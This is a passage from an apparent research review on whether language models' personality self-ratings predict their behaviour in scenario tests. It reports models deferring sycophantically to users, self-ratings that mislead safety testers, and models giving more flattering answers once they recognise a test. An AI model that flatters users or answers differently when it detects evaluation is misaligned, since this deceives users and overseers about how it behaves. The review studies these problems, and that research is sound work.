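Without the implicit bias task, the correlation between the specific ratings and behavior averaged .40 within the same conversation, about the level found in people. Big Five scores barely predicted behavior. In a new conversation, the specific ratings still predicted honesty fairly well but no longer predicted sycophancy. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall, and the correlation for Qwen3 235B fell from .72 to −.14.

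### What the questionnaire does to the conversation

The sycophancy results depended on what came earlier in the conversation. The models almost never switched their answers after the questionnaire about independent judgment, but they switched 43 percent of the time after the one about deferring and 55 percent of the time in a new conversation with no questionnaire. The ratings stayed fairly similar from one conversation to the next (a correlation of .59), but behavior in one conversation was unrelated to behavior in the other (−.02). The questionnaire had worked as a mild instruction, and the high correlation between ratings and behavior in the same conversation largely measured how well that instruction worked. This correlation would falsely reassure a safety tester about a model that defers to users in ordinary use.

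Even a questionnaire that doesn't mention the task can have this effect. When the BFI came first in the same conversation, models switched their answers only 17 percent of the time and turned over an average of 13.2 cards, compared with 8.9 in a new conversation. A rating questionnaire may therefore change the results of a scenario battery that follows it in the same conversation, so it is safer to give them in separate conversations.

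For implicit bias, by contrast, the models' ratings had a strong negative relation with their associations, which hardly changed between conversations (a correlation of .98). Models endorsed unbiased judgment but still produced stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a stable link between self-report and behavior, and compare it to people whose effort to suppress a bias backfires. But someone who wants to know how a model will behave would still be misled by its self-rating, unless they already knew to reverse it.

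### How much the specific ratings predict

The correlations are less precise than 54 observations per model would suggest. On three of the four tasks, each model's observations fall into two clusters, one for each policy. A high correlation then means mostly that the model followed the policy it said it preferred. This is close to a single yes-or-no result per model, and changing the seed or temperature adds little to it. Only the card game shows a smoother relation within each policy.

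The researchers tested this by comparing the two versions under identical settings to see whether a bigger difference in ratings went with a bigger difference in behavior. For the card game, the correlation rose from .22 to .46, so the relation is stronger than it first appears. For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared (−.02), even with the questionnaire in the same conversation. The check doesn't suit the honesty task because its two policies, giving calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, aren't opposites.

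The comparison also puts the Big Five at a disadvantage. Changing a model's seed or temperature doesn't give it a new personality, so the small changes in its Big Five scores are mostly noise. When the researchers repeated the same settings in a second conversation, the Big Five scores from the two conversations correlated only .01 to .10. If we treat .10 as the reliability of the scores, a true correlation of .20, as in people, would shrink to .20 × √.10, or about .06, which is almost exactly what the study found. The specific ratings had real differences to reflect, because the models switched between two opposite policies.

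Kocielnik and colleagues reject noise as the explanation. Their best evidence comes from a part of the study that used 30 persona descriptions in place of the technical settings. With personas, the stability of openness scores between conversations rose from .01 to .61. Openness still had little relation to behavior in the same conversation, with correlations between −.08 and .21 across the three tasks for which the paper reports it. So stable trait scores did not predict single tasks well either, though the highest correlation is about what one would expect given the objection from human psychology. The personas also did not restore the relation that the specific ratings lost in new conversations. No model went from having no relation to having a positive one, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38.

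Big Five scores did somewhat better at comparing models with each other. Models that rated themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks in the card game. The standardized coefficient was .63, larger than any for the specific ratings. But this was one of eight pairs of traits and tasks, across only 11 models, and the relation between openness and implicit bias was significant in the opposite direction from the one expected. Still, the neuroticism result suggests that the correlations within models don't rule out using a broad questionnaire to rank them.

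### Reconciling the two studies

The Google study finds that carefully matched statements predict little, while Kocielnik and colleagues report correlations as high as .67. Much of this difference comes from whether the questionnaire is in the same conversation. In the Google study, the model answers a user's message without the questionnaire in its context, so the right comparison is with Kocielnik and colleagues' results from new conversations. In those conversations, the specific ratings did not predict sycophancy, weakly predicted behavior in the card game, and correlated with implicit bias in the wrong direction. Honesty was the only clear success, and a few models account for most of it.

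The studies also measure different kinds of agreement. Taubenfeld and colleagues compare models with each other and statements within a model. The correlations in the other study compare the same model's ratings and behavior under two policies. A model could reliably prefer the policy it follows, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did for honesty, even if its average rating did not show whether it was more honest than other models.

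Changes in behavior between conversations explain the failure for sycophancy, but they can't be the main reason in the Google study, where each model gave nearly the same advice every time it saw a scenario. A better explanation is that the statements are so general. Someone can agree that people should be future oriented without having decided whether a healthy person with good savings should take a year off to travel. The raters who checked the scenarios confirmed that the choice is evidence about the statement, but the statement leaves out the savings, the user's age and everything else that makes the choice hard. A model can take these details into account consistently even if no general rating sums up its choices.

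*When Do LLM Preferences Predict* (2026) found that models' stated preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave, but did not consistently predict how well they performed on tasks. Researchers could test whether the generality of the statements weakens the relation in the Google study by keeping its scenarios and making the statements more specific. For example, a model would rate "I recommend that people with enough savings take a year off to travel while they are young", and then advise the user in a new conversation. If the ratings then predicted the advice, the problem would be the broad statements used in personality questionnaires. If they still didn't, models would be unable to describe even a narrow habit that they repeat almost every time.

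## Agreement when a prompt assigns the personality

Many of the highest correlations between personality tests for language models come from studies that test a single model under many persona prompts. The scores in these studies vary because the assigned characters differ.

In an invented example, two models take a questionnaire and a scenario battery with no persona assigned. For extraversion, model X scores 70 on the questionnaire and 30 on the battery, and model Y scores 60 and 45. A prompt that assigns a shy character lowers every score by 25 points, and one that assigns an outgoing character raises every score by 25. Within each model, the two tests correlate perfectly across the three conditions. But in all three, X scores higher than Y on the questionnaire and lower on the battery. A model ranking compares the models' average scores, which a correlation across personas within each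 model ignores.

### Two questionnaires and 50 biographies

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models the BFI and the 300-item IPIP-NEO. The study shows how strongly two tests can agree when the variation in scores comes from personas, but it can't show whether self-ratings agree with scenario scores, because both tests are rating questionnaires.

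Each prompt told the model to answer in line with one of 50 short biographies, which give everyday facts rather than traits. One describes someone who blogs about saltwater aquariums, is allergic to peanuts and expects to own a ferret one day. The researchers combined the biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five answer scales, making 1,250 prompts. Every model rated each statement separately under every prompt, and the researchers used its most probable answer. They correlated the two scores for each trait across the 1,250 prompts and averaged the five correlations.

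In the table, B stands for billions of parameters. The last column shows the average correlation, ignoring sign, between a trait on one questionnaire and the four different traits on the second questionnaire. These values are derived from the differences the paper reports.

| Model family | Size | Same trait, base model | Same trait, tuned model | Different traits, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
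| PaLM and Flan-PaLM | 8B | – | .69 | .46 |
| PaLM and Flan-PaLM | 62B | .05 | .87 | .46 |
| PaLM and Flan-PaLM | 540B | – | .90 | .39 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | −.01 | .59 | .44 |
| Llama 2 | 13B | −.01 | .82 | .53 |
| Llama 2 | 70B | .00 | .82 | .43 |
| Mistral | 7B | .03 | .28 | .19 |
| Mixtral | 8x7B | .04 | .80 | .40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not given | – | .84 | .56 |
| GPT-4o mini | not given | – | .81 | .43 |
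| GPT-4o | not given | – | .90 | .42 |

The base models show no agreement. Among the tuned models, agreement is generally higher in larger ones, and the best reach correlations of .90. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the ability to follow instructions and understand language also helps a model emulate a personality. That would explain why the correlations rise with scores on reading and reasoning tests.

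The correlations between different traits are also fairly high, at about .4 to .5 for most tuned models. Some of this may come from prompt wording, because the two questionnaires shared each introduction and answer scale. Wording that leads a model to answer more flatteringly would move its scores on both questionnaires together, whatever the biography. The 1,250 prompts also contain only 50 different characters, so the correlations are less precise than they would be with 1,250 different characters.

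In a second experiment, the prompts directly set a trait to one of nine levels, using 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". For 11 of 12 models, the assigned level had an average rank correlation of at least .80 with the IPIP-NEO score. This is a weaker test than the biographies, because a prompt that calls the character extremely talkative nearly supplies the answers to an extraversion scale.

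### Police officers in both formats

*Measure what Matters* compares a questionnaire with scenarios. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to create 8,500 fictional police officers, each with demographic details drawn from census data, a life history and one of eight archetypes, such as the "Tough Cop". Psychologists wrote 20 scenarios, and GPT-4.1 turned them into 4,000 variations. Each scenario has six options, one for each HEXACO trait. A persona's score for a trait is the share of scenarios in which the persona picks that trait's option.

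In one scenario, an officer finds the door of a closed shop pried open and knows backup is several minutes away. The extraverted option is to move closer and announce one's presence. The honest and conscientious options are both to wait outside, the honest one because rules should apply to everyone and the conscientious one because procedure matters. The options in these original scenarios state motives and feelings as well as actions, so they somewhat resemble questionnaire statements.

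For the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B played 1,504 of the officers, answering the 100-item HEXACO questionnaire and 500 scenarios as each one. The correlations between questionnaire and scenario scores ranged from −.12 for honesty-humility to .50 for extraversion. With this many personas, even the correlation of −.12 is statistically distinguishable from zero. The highest correlation, for extraversion, only matches the average found in people, although the detailed biographies should have made agreement easier.

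The original version of the paper suggests much closer agreement. It reports regressions that predict each scenario score from the questionnaire scores, with an R² (the share of variation that the prediction accounts for) between .86 and .99. The highest value is for honesty-humility, the trait with the negative correlation. The values are probably this high because the regressions had no constant term, in which case R² also reflects how well they predict the average. If personas chose the honest option 40 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, such a regression could have an R² of .99 without predicting any of the differences between personas.

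A later revision adds another regression, which estimates how much a higher trait level raises the odds of choosing that trait's option. The estimates are 1.38 for extraversion, 1.11 for agreeableness, 1.06 for emotionality, 1.04 for honesty-humility, 0.88 for openness and 0.68 for conscientiousness. With an estimate of 1.38, one more unit of the trait multiplies the odds by e^1.38, or about 4. With 0.68, it roughly doubles them. All the estimates are statistically significant except the one for emotionality, which is fairly large but very uncertain (*p* = .11), with a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to 2.3.

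These regressions show that a persona's choices in some scenarios are consistent with its choices in others. They can't show that the two formats agree, because their trait levels come from the scenario answers, not the questionnaire.

The personas also had little influence on any single choice. They accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in responses, compared with 39 percent for the scenarios. The researchers treat the 4 percent as a lower bound because their calculation leaves out cases where a persona reacts to particular situations in its own way. Even 4 percent is enough for stable averages. Over 500 scenarios, the reliability would be about .04 ÷ (.04 + .57 ÷ 500), or .97, where .57 is the unexplained share of the variation. This fits the high correlations the researchers found between repeated runs, from .87 to .99. Noise in the scenario scores is therefore unlikely to explain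 the modest agreement with the questionnaire.

### Officer Wong and Officer Hagedorn

The paper describes two of the officers in detail, and GPT-4.1 plays both. Hung Wong is a "Tough Cop" who values order and authority, and Eleanor Hagedorn is a warm "Reciprocator" who mediates conflicts. The questionnaire scores are in standard deviations from the average, and the scenario scores are percentages of choices.

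| Trait | Wong, questionnaire | Wong, scenarios | Hagedorn, questionnaire | Hagedorn, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | +3.84 | 38.3 | +3.03 | 30.0 |
| Emotionality | −0.59 | 3.3 | +1.09 | 5.0 |
| Extraversion | −1.37 | 5.0 | +1.13 | 11.7 |
| Agreeableness | −0.78 | 6.7 | +1.38 | 26.7 |
| Conscientiousness | +5.38 | 40.0 | +2.38 | 8.3 |
| Openness | 0.00 | 6.7 | +1.88 | 18.3 |

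Wong's questionnaire and scenario scores agree well. His two highest questionnaire traits account for 78 percent of his choices, and the rank correlation across the six traits is .78. Hagedorn's correlation is .60. Conscientiousness is her second-highest trait on the questionnaire but accounts for only 8.3 percent of her choices.

Some mismatch is unavoidable because the six scenario scores have to add up to 100. Hagedorn is above average on every questionnaire trait, and no set of choices could put her above average on all six options. The researchers similarly suggest that the scenarios bring out whichever traits dominate her behavior. But this doesn't explain why a trait near the top of one list falls near the bottom of the other. The scenarios may describe her better than the questionnaire does. A psychologist who read her biography expected honesty-humility, agreeableness and openness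 to dominate, and these are the three she chose most often in the scenarios.

A scenario score can mislead even when the character is known. Officers of the "Avoider" type, who are either lazy or lacking in confidence, chose the conscientious option most often, 46 percent of the time, while other types preferred the honest one. In the scenario with the pried-open door, the conscientious option is to wait for backup. An officer who wants to avoid trouble would also wait, so a choice that fits the Avoider character is wrongly counted as conscientiousness.

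The questionnaire separated the archetypes more clearly than the scenarios did. The researchers conclude that models are better at giving textbook answers about an assigned personality than at behaving in line with it. The scenarios may also have blurred the differences because choosing the option for one trait meant rejecting the options for five others.

### Assigned traits on TRAIT

On TRAIT, a high score for one trait doesn't lower the others. Lee and colleagues told four models that they were high or low in a trait and explained the trait. The table gives GPT-4's average scores over three prompt templates, and the last column shows how much the high scores varied between templates.

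| Trait | No persona | Told to be low | Told to be high | High, by template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 58.4 | 0.9 | 94.4 | 90.4 to 97.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 92.6 | 6.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 to 99.2 |
| Extraversion | 35.3 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 90.3 to 99.5 |
| Agreeableness | 85.5 | 0.1 | 97.8 | 97.3 to 98.1 |
| Neuroticism | 24.4 | 3.2 | 85.6 | 75.0 to 94.3 |
| Machiavellianism | 11.0 | 2.7 | 98.8 | 98.5 to 99.1 |
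| Narcissism | 7.5 | 2.2 | 99.4 | 99.1 to 99.5 |
| Psychopathy | 0.3 | 0.0 | 72.3 | 37.3 to 99.7 |

GPT-4 follows the assigned level almost perfectly for most traits, except psychopathy. When prompted to be high in psychopathy, it scored 37.3, 80.0 and 99.7 on the three templates. GPT-4 can identify the psychopathic options, since it chose nearly all of them with one template. Lee and colleagues suspect that alignment tuning makes this trait in particular harder to induce. But GPT-3.5, which is also tuned, averaged 98.9, so any such effect varies between models.

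Scores also vary much more across persona prompts than across models. GPT-4's extraversion score ranges from 3 to 96 depending on the persona, whereas the 14 tuned models without a persona all score between 27 and 47. By the formula for restriction of range, two tests that correlate .20 across models would correlate about .63 across personas with four times the spread. This calculation assumes that the two tests' scores are related in the same way in both cases, which is doubtful.

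Assigned personalities can also make separate traits look like one. In Lee and colleagues' TRAIT scores under persona prompts, Machiavellianism and narcissism correlated .97, compared with .25 in people. Psychopathy correlated .95 with narcissism and .90 with Machiavellianism. A model told to be narcissistic evidently also acts Machiavellian and psychopathic. Under such prompts, a test of narcissism could agree about as closely with a test of Machiavellianism as with another test of narcissism.

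The same study compared how often each test's scores moved in the prompted direction across eight models. TRAIT scores did so in 77.5 percent of cases for the Big Five and 83.3 percent for the Dark Triad, compared with 45.0 percent for the BFI and 33.3 percent for the SD-3. Serapio-García and colleagues, by contrast, found that persona prompts had a strong effect on IPIP-NEO scores. Refusals probably explain much of the difference. Several of the eight models refused to answer most of the questionnaire statements in at least one format, and a refused statement can't reflect a persona. Serapio-García and colleagues avoided refusals by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers.

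### From the character to the model

All these results may show only that a model can match answers to a trait in both formats. A novelist could fill in a questionnaire and a scenario test for each of fifty characters, and the two sets of scores would agree closely. That agreement would show that the novelist knows what shy and outgoing people are like, but not whether the novelist is outgoing. A model can do the same without a personality of its own by choosing answers that suit the description, much as models can fake a good or bad result when a prompt tells them to.

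Serapio-García and colleagues treat a model's trait scores as valid only if its answers pass all their checks of reliability and validity, including agreement between the questionnaires. The base model PaLM 62B failed these checks. The internal consistency of its scales ranged from −.55 to .67, so its answers to statements about the same trait were often barely related. If such a model's self-rating differed from its scenario score, we could learn nothing about the two formats from the difference.

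The reply is sound, but it supports using persona prompts only as a screening test. If a model fails, its scores need another explanation before anyone reads them as trait levels. That explanation may be a lack of understanding, but not always, as GPT-4's psychopathy scores show. A base model may also have stable habits but not follow the instruction to play a character. If a model passes, its answers could reflect the trait, but without an assigned character they could still reflect something else.

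Scores from the two formats were almost unrelated across Contreras's 25 models when they answered as themselves, even though the leading models should have no trouble understanding what "verbose" means in a statement or a scenario. *Measure what Matters* reports a similar result on a smaller scale. Without a persona, the model scored lowest on conscientiousness in the questionnaire but chose the conscientious option most often in the scenarios.

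When told to be extraverted, GPT-4 chose the outgoing option in 96 percent of TRAIT's situations. Its score of 35 without an assigned personality therefore reflects what it does by default on those items, not an inability to recognize or select outgoing actions. These results don't show that the model's self-rating will match this default, or that the two tests will agree on which of two assistants is more extraverted.

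Results from tests with persona prompts are more directly useful for a product that runs with such a prompt, such as a simulated patient for training doctors, because the test can use the product's own prompt. But agreement between two tests isn't enough to show how the product will behave, since *The Personality Illusion* found that persona prompts changed self-ratings but hardly changed behavior.

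A single study could separate variation between assigned personalities from variation between models. Researchers would give a few dozen models both the scenario test and the Likert questionnaire, once with each of the same 50 biographies and once with no biography. Correlations across biographies within each model would show whether its scores on the two tests rise and fall together as the assigned personality changes. To find out whether the tests rank the models similarly when no personality is assigned, researchers would correlate the no-biography scores across models.

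## Why the two kinds of test disagree

A model's self-rating depends on how it uses the rating scale and what it is willing to claim about itself, while its scenario score depends on which situations the test contains and what the model treats as good advice. Any of these factors can make the two scores differ. Some shift every model's score in the same direction, which changes trait levels, and others shift the scores of different models in different directions, which changes the model ranking.

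### Refusals and the order of the options

Many chatbots from 2024 refused to describe themselves. When Lee and colleagues let eight models answer the BFI freely, the models refused 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.1 percent on TRAIT's Big Five items. The gap was similar for the Dark Triad, at 45.7 percent on the SD-3 and 3.3 percent on TRAIT. Mistral-7B-instruct, for example, answered "You are talkative" with a statement that it had no preferences or emotions. A model has no such reason to refuse a scenario question, such as how a user should spend a day at a country fair, because the question doesn't ask the model to describe itself.

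Refusals also depend on the model and the prompt. GPT-3.5 never refused a BFI statement, while Tulu2-7B refused all of them with one prompt and 11 percent with another. Two models' self-ratings can therefore come from different sets of statements, which makes them hard to compare with each other, let alone with a scenario score.

Refusals are a smaller problem in newer models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave a large set of questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4, and got a usable number 93 percent of the time. Refusals can't explain the near-zero correlation between the formats in Contreras's study, because the models in that study rated every statement 30 times.

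Lee and colleagues then reversed the order of the options and counted how often the level of a model's answer changed. It changed for 62.0 percent of BFI statements and 33.5 percent of TRAIT items. Random answers would change level 50 percent of the time on TRAIT, where each answer is either high or low. On the BFI's five-point scale, they would change about 64 percent of the time if neutral counted as a separate level, which would make the models' BFI answers barely more stable than guesses.

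With two of the three prompts, Tulu2-7B and Mistral-7B-sft changed their answers to all 44 BFI statements when the options were reordered, which is less consistent than random guessing. A model that always chose the same letter at one end of the list would produce this result. TRAIT's standard scoring cancels much of this bias by averaging over two arrangements of the options, but a questionnaire given in only one order leaves it in the score.

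### Answering toward one end of the scale

The most thorough study of such habits is by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 tuned models the 300-item IPIP-NEO and a set of questionnaires and tasks about risk. Their method treats each answer as a sum:

answer = *m* + *k* × (θ − *m*) + *b* + noise

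Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the trait. The sign *k* is +1 for a direct statement and −1 for a reversed one. The response bias *b* is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, regardless of the statement's content. A neurotic respondent agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", so the trait moves the two answers in opposite directions, while the bias moves both in the same direction.

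This makes it possible to estimate both from the average answers to direct and reversed statements:

trait = *m* + (direct − reversed) ÷ 2

bias = (direct + reversed) ÷ 2 − *m*

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the direct statements for neuroticism and 3.6 on the reversed ones. Its trait estimate is 3.3, close to neutral, and its bias is +0.9. Someone would call the model neurotic if they used only the direct statements and calm if they used only the reversed ones.

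People who agree with direct statements mostly disagree with reversed ones. Across 20,993 people, the correlation between the average answers to the two kinds of statement was between −.69 and −.82, depending on the trait. Across the 56 models, it was between +.61 and +.81. If ρ is this correlation, the share of the systematic differences that comes from bias is (1 + ρ) ÷ 2, which is 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models.

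The result holds without the five models that gave the same number for all 300 statements. The correlations are still between +.55 and +.74, which puts the share of bias at 78 to 87 percent. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result, since leaving out reversed statements that contain a negation changed the correlations by at most .08. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The ten proprietary models had an average bias about half that of the open models, but still more than twice that of the average person.

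Some models lean toward agreement and others toward disagreement, so the bias is not simply acquiescence. It is not social desirability either, because a model giving socially desirable answers would agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", and this method would count that pattern as a trait rather than a bias.

### How much of the bias gets into a trait score

Reversed statements cancel part of the bias. If a share *p* of a scale's statements is reversed, the usual trait score is

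score = trait + (1 − 2*p*) × bias

The bias cancels out if half of a questionnaire's statements are reversed, but it all goes into the score if none are. The source questionnaires for TRAIT vary widely in the share of statements they reverse, so Meyer and colleagues' results imply a different amount of disagreement for each trait. The last column below gives an estimate of the highest correlation across models that each scale could have with a perfect, unbiased scenario score.

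| Scale | Reversed statements | Weight of the bias | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI extraversion | 3 of 8 | 0.25 | .79 |
| SD-3 narcissism | 3 of 9 | 0.33 | .78 |
| SD-3 psychopathy | 2 of 9 | 0.56 | .60 |
| BFI openness | 2 of 10 | 0.60 | .55 |
| SD-3 Machiavellianism | 0 of 9 | 1.00 | .39 |

The BFI estimates assume that each trait has as much response bias as the same trait on the IPIP-NEO, and the SD-3 estimates assume that bias makes up 85 percent of the systematic differences. Both sets ignore noise, so real correlations would be lower. The order of the estimates is more informative than their exact values. If response bias is the main cause of disagreement, the BFI and TRAIT should rank models most similarly on extraversion, and the SD-3 and TRAIT should agree least on Machiavellianism.

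The same formula limits how much of the disagreement bias can explain. About half of the statements in Contreras's 12 dimensions were reversed, so most of the bias should have canceled, yet the self-ratings were unrelated to the scenario scores. Perhaps the models differed little once the bias was removed. In Meyer and colleagues' data, the models differ widely in bias but score near the midpoint on the traits themselves. Small errors would then decide how a balanced questionnaire ranks the models.

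Bias also can't explain a gap that all models share, because it goes in both directions and should largely average out across models. All 14 tuned models in Lee and colleagues' study chose the outgoing option in fewer than half of TRAIT's situations.

Response bias also affects multiple-choice tests. In Meyer and colleagues' lottery tasks, some models kept choosing the option with a certain label, whether it was risky or safe. On average, the bias was larger for the risk measures than for the personality measures, and it was less stable between questionnaires and tasks than within either type. A model that tends to agree on a rating scale may therefore show no similar bias when it chooses between labeled options, and the two tests would then rank it differently for reasons unrelated to any trait.

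The bias is stable within a model, so it is a property of the model, though not the trait named on the test. Meyer and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the profiles are artifacts of the tests rather than properties of the models. The stability of the bias also helps to reconcile their result with *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which finds that questionnaire profiles carry stable information about which model produced them, and that missing answers add to it. A consistent tendency to answer 4 would help to identify a model just as well as real extraversion would.

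### Statements that name the trait

A statement such as "has a forgiving nature" makes it obvious that the test is about agreeableness. A model can recognize the trait and give the answer that suits a good assistant, without behaving that way when a user asks for help.

Song, Choi and colleagues tested this with eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025). The models rated themselves on the BFI and on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures ten basic values such as benevolence and power. For comparison, the researchers used 104 real queries from chatbot logs and advice forums, each with five possible responses. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each response was to their own thinking. A response counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people tended to identify with it.

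The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the full text of each response, then averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for each trait or value. This method is close to a scenario battery, but it measures what a model is likely to write rather than which lettered option it picks.

Song and colleagues then ranked the five traits, or the ten values, within each model. The rankings from the questionnaire and from the responses had an average correlation of .31 for values and .26 for traits. A long and a short version of the same questionnaire correlated at .74 for values and .77 for traits. These figures describe the order of traits or values within a model, so they do not show whether the two methods rank models alike.

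Because there are only five traits to rank, the results for single models vary widely. The correlation between the BFI and the responses was −.50 for Gemma 3 27B and .90 for Qwen3 235B. For Qwen3 235B, the two versions of the BFI agreed much less with each other (.21) than the longer version did with the responses. The difference between the averages is still larger than chance would easily produce (*p* = .016 for traits and .004 for values).

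Any model assigns a low probability to a long or oddly worded response, so when responses are scored by probability, a trait can rank low because of how its responses are written. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability per token, which removes the effect of length but not of unusual wording, and the gap remained. Power ranked higher in the responses than on the questionnaire in all eight models, which could reflect either the models or the wording of the responses.

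### Hiding the trait words

Song and colleagues tested whether seven models could recognize what a statement measures. They showed each model an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored between .69 and .83 on the four questionnaires and .09 on the responses. The score on the responses is low partly because each response got its label from a statistical pattern in people's ratings, and that pattern may not be visible in the text. For example, one response labeled for agreeableness is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

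The better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers rewrote all 84 statements from the BFI and the longer values questionnaire to make the trait less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait that a statement belonged to explained 49 percent of the variation in a model's answers to the original BFI and 24 percent with the rewritten version, and the share fell in all eight models. For the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53 to 43 percent, a change that could be due to chance (*p* = .078). The rewritten questionnaires also agreed somewhat better with the responses.

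Recognizable words make a model's self-ratings look more coherent than they otherwise would, but the rewriting may have changed more than recognizability. For example, continuing to talk after everyone else has run out of things to say is less appealing than being talkative, so a model could reasonably endorse being talkative but not the other.

Recognition also helps to explain why persona prompts can work on only one kind of test. When a prompt assigned an age, gender, education or political orientation, answers to the longer values questionnaire shifted much as they differ between real groups of people, with an average similarity of .60 (1 means an identical pattern of change). The probabilities of the responses also shifted, but in a pattern unrelated to the human one (−.03). A model that recognizes a statement about tradition can use what it has learned about older people, whereas a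 query about a cinema outing contains much less that it can link to a persona.

This explanation probably matters less for TRAIT than for Song and colleagues' responses. TRAIT's options express their traits so clearly that raters almost always identified the high and low ones, and GPT-4 chose nearly all the outgoing options when told to be extraverted. If models adjust their answers whenever they recognize a trait, they could do so on TRAIT too.

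### Better answers when the test is obvious

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, measured how much recognizing a test can change a model's self-ratings. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of 1 to 20 statements and gave each batch in a new conversation. They varied only the batch size and kept the full set of statements the same.

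GPT-4's answers became more flattering as it received more questionnaire statements at once. When the number rose from 1 to 20, its extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change over the five traits was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality test from five random statements more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a test had about the same effect as showing it five statements at once.

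Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, explains at most part of the shift toward desirable answers. When the researchers reworded every statement so that agreement meant a low score, GPT-4's answers still shifted in the desirable direction, but by about half as much.

On the 0–100 scale, GPT-4's extraversion was 50 when it was given one statement at a time and about 69 when given twenty at once. In the studies compared earlier, it scored 62.5 on the BFI and 35 on TRAIT. Although the questionnaires and versions of GPT-4 differ, this suggests that desirability could account for perhaps half of the 27-point gap between the BFI and TRAIT scores.

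Desirability does not easily explain GPT-4's scores for narcissism and neuroticism. If self-ratings were more flattering than scenario scores, models should rate themselves as less narcissistic and neurotic than their advice suggests, but GPT-4's self-ratings on both traits are well above its TRAIT scores. Desirability could cause these gaps only if it affected scenario answers more than self-ratings. That is possible, because the kind and sensible option is easy to spot in many scenarios, but nobody has shown it.

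Desirability can also affect rankings, because it shifts some models' answers more than others'. When the number of statements presented at a time rose from 1 to 10, GPT-4's answers moved by an average of 0.71 points, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.41 and Llama 2's by 0.12. The ranking of these models could therefore depend on whether a study presents the whole questionnaire at once or one statement at a time.

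These results are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues, who found little sign of socially desirable answering. They showed each statement in a new conversation, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues found the least of it. They also looked at differences between models, and a flattering answer that nearly all models give doesn't create such differences.

### Claims about feelings

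Many questionnaire statements describe an inner state. To agree with "worries a lot", a model has to claim that it worries, and models differ in whether they will make such a claim. Scenarios seldom require one. For example, a model can advise a nervous user to prepare for the worst without saying anything about its own feelings.

To look for patterns shared across questionnaires, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues reduced each of 45 questionnaires to a single score per model. One component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation in these scores across the 50 models. Even closely related models could differ widely on this component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all the models.

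To interpret the component, the researchers also asked each model to answer as a typical human. This reduced disagreement between the models on many statements, presumably because they have similar ideas about people. The component correlated .86 with a score based on the statements where disagreement fell most. This suggests that the models differ partly in what they will say about themselves, not in their knowledge of worry or daydreaming.

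But willingness to claim an inner life accounts for only part of the component. Three raters who had not been told the hypothesis judged 300 statements on six properties. Statements about inner life were more closely tied to the high end of the component (a standardized coefficient of .23), and socially desirable statements to the low end (−.41). Together, the six properties explained 22 percent of the differences between statements. The 47.1 percent figure doesn't apply to ordinary trait scores, because each questionnaire contributed a single score built from its own strongest pattern. The BFI-2, for example, counted once rather than once for each of its five traits.

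A follow-up paper, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), splits the component in two. One part covers distress, loss of control and questionable ambitions, with statements such as "gaining power is one of my ambitions". The other covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, with statements such as "even little things can make me happy". The researchers measured each part with three sets of statements: items from existing questionnaires, paraphrases of those items, and new statements on the same themes. Scores for the same part correlated .84 between sets, and scores for different parts only .27.

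The distress items show most clearly that a model's self-rating can differ from what the model can express. The quarter of models with the lowest scores endorsed these items at .19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when answering as themselves, and at .47 when simulating a person. The quarter with the highest scores hardly changed, from .54 to .58. The lowest-scoring models can evidently express more distress than they attribute to themselves.

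Response bias could contribute to these scores, because only 4 of the 24 statements on each scale are reversed. By the formula above, two thirds of any bias would go into the score. But bias can't be the main cause, because a tendency to give high numbers would raise both parts together, and they are only weakly related. That tendency should also have affected the models' answers when they simulated a person.

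If claims about feelings cause much of the disagreement, the two kinds of test should agree least on neuroticism and better on conscientiousness, where BFI items describe behavior such as finishing tasks. Bhandari and colleagues' results fit this to some extent, since different questionnaires disagreed most on neuroticism. Some Dark Triad statements, such as those about ambition or revenge, might cause the same problem.

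Two results don't fit an explanation based on claims about feelings. Contreras's statements concern chatbot habits, such as adding unrequested detail, and Taubenfeld and colleagues reworded theirs to describe advice. The self-ratings in both studies were still poor guides to the scenario scores.

### How the situation changes the choice

A model gives one general answer to a questionnaire item but many specific answers in a scenario battery. In TRAIT, models often choose differently across the five situations for the same personality description. For agreeableness, Lee and colleagues report that eight models' choices were split three to two for 51.9 percent of the descriptions and were all the same for 11.7 percent.

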